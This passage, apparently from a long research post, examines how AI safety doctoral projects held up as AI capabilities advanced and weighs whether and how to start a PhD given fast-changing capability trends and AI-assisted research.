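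The conclusion of the thesis suggests testing the framework in more complex settings, namely Atari games and physical robots, and does not mention language models. Other researchers have kept using the framework for reward learning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six types of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to teach reward functions across several MDPs. Two papers are little evidence, but they fit the pattern in Skalse's row, where researchers used general mathematics mainly in the area it came from.

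### Daniel Filan: looking for parts in a neural network

*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) is about interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Much of this research looks for features, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture. Filan asked whether a network also has separate parts, like the subroutines of a computer program, that a person could study one at a time.

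He treated the neurons as points and the weights between them as links. An algorithm divided the neurons into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. A division's score is the sum of the shares of each group's total link strength that lead outside the group. If two groups each have 10 percent of their link strength leading outside, the score is 0.2. Two groups picked at random would score about 1.

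Trained image classifiers usually had lower scores than untrained ones, and often lower scores than copies with their own weights shuffled. The groups also tended to matter more to a network's performance than random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. This did not hold for every group, and it remained unclear exactly what the groups did.

In the last study, Filan and his collaborators used more common interpretability tools on networks that had learned the reward function of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to a coin. The networks predicted rewards well on ordinary frames. On one edited frame, a network predicted a reward of 9.8. After 128 small adjustments that increased the prediction, the frame looked almost entirely like random pixels, and the network predicted a reward of 1,217. Hendrycks and Gleave had worried about learned rewards that fail in this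 way. The tools helped Filan find such failures but did not give him a solid understanding of what the networks were computing.

The goal of understanding what a network computes carried over, because it is a major problem for language models too. The method of dividing neurons into groups has mostly not carried over so far. Filan wrote that it is not obvious how to turn a transformer's attention layers into a set of weighted links, or whether single neurons are the right points to link. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites his clustering paper. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) looks for similar parts in RL agents, but builds mainly on another group's training method.

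Filan later managed research at MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, and worked on risk assessment at METR, according to METR's page *Daniel Filan*.

His thesis is the clearest example of using a method that depended on one kind of system to study a question that didn't. The other two theses also fit the idea that problems last when they concern what a capable system might do wrong. But almost every AI safety thesis is about that, so this was an easy test of the idea. A harder test would need safety theses whose problems disappeared, and people are less likely to write about those.

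### Who is missing from the record

The three extra theses are also less independent than they might seem. Stuart Russell advised Shah and Filan, as he had Hadfield-Menell and Gleave, and was on Milli's committee. Anca Dragan advised Shah and Milli. The theses might show the same pattern only because a few advisers' taste led Berkeley students to choose problems that lasted.

Everyone in the table has well-known papers and later work that is easy to find. The table would therefore leave out a student who gave up in 2021 because GPT-3 had overtaken the topic, or someone who gradually moved away from AI safety. *PhD*, a page on a personal website, describes a machine learning doctorate that its writer began at Bristol in 2019, wanting to work on AI safety. The thesis ended up covering a mixture of subjects, including Covid epidemiology and the methods of social science, with "some safety work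 in there if you squint." The doctorate was a success by the usual measures, but a search for AI safety theses would probably miss it.

Much of the evidence also comes from the researchers themselves. Leike and Chan both say their early work taught them to do research, but neither can know what he would have learned in the same years at a company. Turner judged AUP soon after leaving the subject, while Skalse defended his agenda when he had nearly finished a thesis on it. People in those positions are likely to judge even the same project differently.

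Whether a project looks stranded also depends on when it is judged. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objected that impact measures such as AUP work only in fairly simple environments like gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. On that evidence, anyone filling in the table in March 2025 would have marked AUP as stranded. Overman and Bayati published a version of AUP for language-model agents 14 months later. Assistance games would also have looked stranded in 2023, and some of the table's current "stranded" entries may be wrong in a few years.

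A better study would follow everyone who began a doctorate in AI safety in a particular year, such as 2017, including those who left. Counts of safety papers by topic and year would solve part of the problem, because they would show which subjects shrank as well as which produced famous results. But they would leave out students who quit before publishing anything.

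## Choosing a long project while capabilities change quickly

In November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used mostly software tasks. They measured a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it, and looked for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A four-year doctorate lasts 48 months, or 13.3 doublings. If the trend held throughout, the length would grow by a factor of

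$$2^{48/3.6} \approx 10{,}000.$$

The best public models could do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work. No test contains tasks of that length, and nobody could time a person on one. The ten-thousandfold factor shows how much a student's assumptions could change during a degree, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a forecast.

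### Why the factor of 10,000 is not a forecast

One reason is that the doubling time keeps changing. When METR (2026) updated the measure, it noted that its original data showed task length doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave separate doubling times for different periods. The last column of the table extends each doubling time over four years.

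| Period | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 120 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 240 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 1,800 times |
| METR's figure from November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10,000 times |

A student who extrapolated from the 2024 pace would have expected about a fortieth of the growth that the newest figure implies. The pace could also fall again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still growth of ten times a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

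Progress in capabilities could speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The range of uncertainty is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

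Even forecasts for a single year are hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is quite close to her original guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

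It is also unclear what a longer task means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he handled the uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

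Real work may be harder still for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's benchmark, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

For someone choosing a research topic, the most relevant weakness of AI models is in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a program can check the answer, and no program can quickly check whether a new research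 direction was a good choice.

A student who starts now should expect their tools to change a lot, probably most for work with checkable answers. They can't predict from the trend in capabilities which research questions will still matter in 2030.

### Whether to start a doctorate at all

Gleave and colleagues recommend a doctorate mainly to people who want to become research leads, who they say come up with research ideas, filter them and decide how to respond to the results. They think learning to do this usually takes about five years. A doctorate therefore looks like a poor plan if transformative AI is likely within five years and a much better one if it is ten years away, since that leaves about five years to use the skill.

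They argue that a mentor can give feedback faster than experiments can. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone might test only about ten in five years. An experienced mentor can often say at once whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one a week gets about 250 opinions in those five years. Engineers at a company learn more quickly than doctoral students how to run experiments, but managers often choose the agenda. Independent researchers can choose their own agenda, but most struggle to find a mentor with enough time.

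A mentor's opinion is only a prediction based on experience with earlier systems. In 2019, an adviser in natural language processing might have given excellent weekly feedback on a topic that GPT-3 was about to make pointless. Gleave and colleagues advise students to learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can, which should help if those researchers don't all have the same background.

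One reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and a style of writing meant to sound clever. Gleave agreed that students should avoid advisers who teach these, but thought that even a mediocre programme teaches habits that AI safety research often lacks, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals. He and his colleagues also conceded that if current approaches to safety are more or less enough, the most valuable work may be carrying them out, which needs fewer research leads.

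In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai made the more modest argument that applying is worth considering, since it takes a few days to a few weeks of work and around $80 in fees per programme. Someone who applies in December usually starts the following September and can decide over the summer whether to go. At METR's latest pace, the length of tasks that models can do would grow five- or sixfold in those nine months, so applicants could decide with considerably better information than they had when they applied. Chughtai himself was very unsure when he applied and became more convinced over the following year.

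He is right that applying doesn't commit anyone to anything, but it only determines who can make the decision later. He gives those people little help in deciding. He also assumes that starting a doctorate doesn't lock a student in, which critics of doctorates dispute.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany. The writer points out that doctorates take three to seven years depending on the country, and that most papers never affect anything outside academia. People inside an AI company hear about urgent problems as they arise and can get their solutions adopted, whereas academics often have to guess what the problems are. The writer also regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, although an academic can often show that an idea works on a small model and hope that a company will scale it up.

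The seven doctoral cases partly support staying close to current practice. Ethan Perez benefited greatly from working with a model that very few students could use. But a student with access to the newest systems in 2017 would not have learned much about language models from them, because companies too were excited about game-playing agents. Staying close to current practice helps with current problems, but a long project also depends on what practice will be like several years later.

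The same writer accepts that a doctorate can be a good way to develop research taste, and that for some people it is the best job available. One reader called it the easiest source of research funding for anyone who doesn't already have a doctorate. To avoid lock-in, the writer decided before starting that they would reconsider later and be prepared to leave. By then they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work, and the earlier decision made it easier to leave.

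### How much the timeline should count

An adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued in early 2023 that all this depends more on the person than on the date of advanced AI. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* uses a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that it already existed by the site's definition, and a 41 percent chance that it would take more than six years. Suppose that work done after AGI is worthless and that a doctorate delays a whole career by six years. The delayed career then keeps

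$$\frac{41}{100-9} \approx 45\%$$

of its value, so the delay pays if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective. The right doctorate might well do that for someone who suits it.

The adviser thought less was lost than it seemed, because doctoral students produce research while they learn. Alex Turner's thesis was one example, though Turner wished he had stopped working on its main topics earlier.

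The calculation depends on the forecast more than the title suggests. If the chance of having more than six years were 20 percent instead of 45, the doctorate would have to make someone five times as effective. A reader made the related point that changing a median estimate from 25 years to 20 hardly matters, while the probability of having less than ten years matters a lot.

The same reader objected that early work is worth more than late work. If the field is still growing by 10 or 20 percent a year when the danger arrives, an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people could do in ten years. The adviser replied that a doctorate removes the least experienced years of a career instead of postponing all of it, and that people working just before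 AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. Both effects seem real, but neither the reader nor the adviser could say how large they are.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes that aspiring researchers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date as if it were certain, and estimate how much good each plan would do. They would then multiply each estimate by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. The aim is to stop people with little experience from dropping everything to plan for the shortest timeline, where they might achieve very little.

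But this counts the good each plan would do in only one scenario. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come soon or late. Joining a safety team now would do 4 units of good if AGI comes soon and 2 if it comes late. A doctorate would do none if AGI comes soon and 5 if it comes late.

| Plan | AGI soon | AGI late | Score under the procedure | Average over both futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a team now | 4 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 3 |
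| Doctorate | 0 | 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure favours the doctorate, even though joining the team does more good on average. Anyone using the procedure should therefore score every plan in every future, which takes only a few more estimates.

Readers raised other problems. Someone who treats a date as certain has no reason to choose a plan that would show them whether they were wrong. Beginners may overestimate how long they need before they can contribute, since a few people have done useful work within their first year. Timelines had repeatedly shortened, so a person who noticed this should perhaps allow for them to shorten again.

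*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026, took up the same question. It separates how likely a timeline is from how much good a person could do if it came true, which it calls leverage. It seems doubtful that a first-year student would have more leverage on short timelines, because the student will have had little time to learn. People often assume that leverage is higher on short timelines because fewer others will have time to help.

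### A choice between two projects

Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between two projects. Project A is worth 10 if today's kind of AI system is still the main one when the student finishes, which has probability $p$, and nothing otherwise. Project B is worth 4 either way. On average A is worth $10p$, so it is the better choice if $p$ is more than 0.4.

Now suppose that the student can see midway that A has failed, and can switch to B for half its value. A is then worth

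$$10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p,$$

which is more than 4 as soon as $p$ is above 0.25. The last column below shows how much the freedom to switch adds, compared with the best the student could do without it.

| $p$ | A with no switching | A with switching | B | Value of being free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
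| 0.8 | 8 | 8.4 | 4 | 0.4 |

The freedom to change topic is worth most to a student who would otherwise be undecided. For that student it is worth 1.2, or nearly a third of the value of project B. It is worth nothing to a student who thinks A is a bad bet anyway, and fairly little to one who is nearly sure of A. A student who can't tell whether current systems will last should therefore care a lot about whether an adviser would let them change topic, and might reasonably prefer an adviser who would to a more famous one.

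The value also depends on when the switch happens. If the student can save only a quarter of B's value, because the change comes late and the thesis needs related papers, $p$ has to be above one third. The same threshold applies if a switch would save half of B's value but the student has only a 50% chance of noticing in time. Noticing may be the harder part, since a student can keep publishing good papers on a topic that no longer matters to anyone building AI systems.

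A failed project can still be worth something, however. Most of the students in the seven cases kept useful skills, and researchers later took up two of the stranded subjects again. A student who switches gives up the chance to benefit from such a revival. Switching saves 2 points in the example, so a student who thinks A has more than a one in five chance of recovering its full value of 10 would do better on average to stay. Joar Skalse stayed with RL, and developers returned to it before he had submitted his thesis. A student whose funding ended in 2023 could have made the same judgement and finished too early to benefit.

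A side project can provide some of the same insurance without a change of thesis, as MMLU did for Dan Hendrycks.

### When AI can write the proofs

These calculations treat AI as something that changes which topics matter, but AI systems now also do part of the research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. A computer had checked OpenAI's proof, but Aaronson added that hardly any of the results seemed to be understood by any human yet.

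AI speeds up some parts of a doctoral project more than others. Lawrence Chan spent much of his 19 months on the bandit paper training a network, proving theorems and revising, all of which a student with current AI tools could probably do much faster. Chan later wished for an application to real human data, which AI could speed up less because participants still have to learn what they like at their own pace.

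Faster proofs would also have done little for Turner's power-seeking papers, because more theorems would still have treated reward as the agent's goal. AI therefore shortens a thesis most when the research question is already fixed and the remaining work can be checked. It will shorten a thesis less if the work depends on a new definition, a choice of what to measure or a study of people, at least while models remain weak at judging research directions.

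Theoretical computer scientists have already started to change how they give credit. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, shows 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference introduced the rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding those problems or why anyone studies them.

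The committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission under its authors' names, and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work for 20 to 30 minutes. It allows authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it. The STOC call for papers requires every listed author to be human. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

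Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, supported much of this but saw some drawbacks for students. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he worried that the limit might hurt students whose advisers work on many papers, and that reviewers might judge non-native English speakers by their videos.

In a statement quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), a group of theory faculty proposed a similar change in hiring. They want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the research at a blackboard. Under this proposal, a student who starts now could have at most three works count, while candidates with long publication lists from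 before July 2026 would still benefit from them.

Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that judging applicants on three papers is common, though not universal, in Europe, and that research funders in Germany and the Netherlands also look at only a few. If American departments do the same, a student who needs three good papers instead of eight decent ones could more easily abandon a weak topic. Thesis committees may still want the papers to be related, and nobody knows yet how many departments will make this change.

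Both changes come from theory, but most AI safety students publish at machine learning conferences, where submissions have also risen sharply. ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Reviewers there face the same problem, though they may choose different rules.

AI assistance can make a risky project like A more or less attractive. If tools let a student who drops A still complete three quarters of B, the student gets 3 points after switching instead of 2, and A is the better choice once $p$ is above about 0.14. But someone else with the same tools may finish A first. If that risk lowers A's value from 10 to 6, the threshold rises to one third. A student should worry most about being beaten to a result when the problem is famous and a computer can check the answer, as with the Unique Games Conjecture.

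Students can't easily choose a project that AI won't be able to do, because they would have to predict what AI will be capable of in four years. In *A Subversive Message of Hope*, the theorist Omer Reingold (2026) was hopeful about his field but admitted to having no secret list of things that people will always do better. Moshkovitz imagined a future in which mathematics is wonderful for people with creative ideas, because AI could help to check and carry them out. That future would suit the kind of research lead Gleave and colleagues describe, as long as models don't become as good at coming up with ideas.

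### Tests for a proposal

None of the explanations for why some projects lasted fits every case, but several suggest questions a student can ask before committing several years to a topic.

The most useful question to ask about a long project is probably what would happen to it if a much better model came out next year. Better models made Perez's question more important, but they left little to do on the dissertation topics that Chris Callison-Burch tried on GPT-3. The answer isn't always obvious in advance. The tests of office assistants suggest that better models might make side effects rarer, even though side effects look like a problem that better models would make more important, as they did Perez's.

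It also helps to write the research question without naming any kind of AI system. Adam Gleave's question about hidden weaknesses, for example, applies equally to a Go program and a chatbot. But Jan Leike's questions about ideal agents would meet this test too, so the student should also be able to name at least one existing system for which the answer would matter.

If the project is mathematical, the student can remove its assumptions one at a time and check what still works. Turner's AUP penalty was still usable without its auxiliary goals, whereas nobody can calculate Skalse's STARC distance without the true reward function. A result that passes this test may still not be useful. The power-seeking theorem still holds without its assumption of optimal behaviour, but it can't predict what a particular model will do.

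Students can avoid a lot of argument by trying an idea on a current system. Turner's team tried its steering method on a language model after seeing it work on only a few mazes. Two months on such a trial is a small part of a four-year degree. But assistance games would have failed such a trial for years, until researchers found better ways to solve them. A failed trial is therefore better evidence about the available tools than about the problem, and a student who still thinks the problem is important might set it aside for now rather than reject it.

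Given how credit is changing, students should also check whether they could explain the main result at a blackboard and say why it matters. STOC's committee and the hiring proposal both ask for roughly this. The test is whether the student ends up understanding the result, so it shouldn't rule out using AI to get there. Even Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to extract its main claims.

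Finally, the student can write down a date for reconsidering the project and the evidence that would make them stop. The writer who quit a doctorate in Germany found that doing this made leaving easier, and a similar note might have helped Turner stop sooner. The choice of evidence matters. If Skalse had decided to stop unless developers were using his theorems by 2023, he would have given up a year before o1. Evidence against his argument about the limits of imitation, such as a language model that invented new strategies without RL, would have been a better reason to stop than a lack of users.
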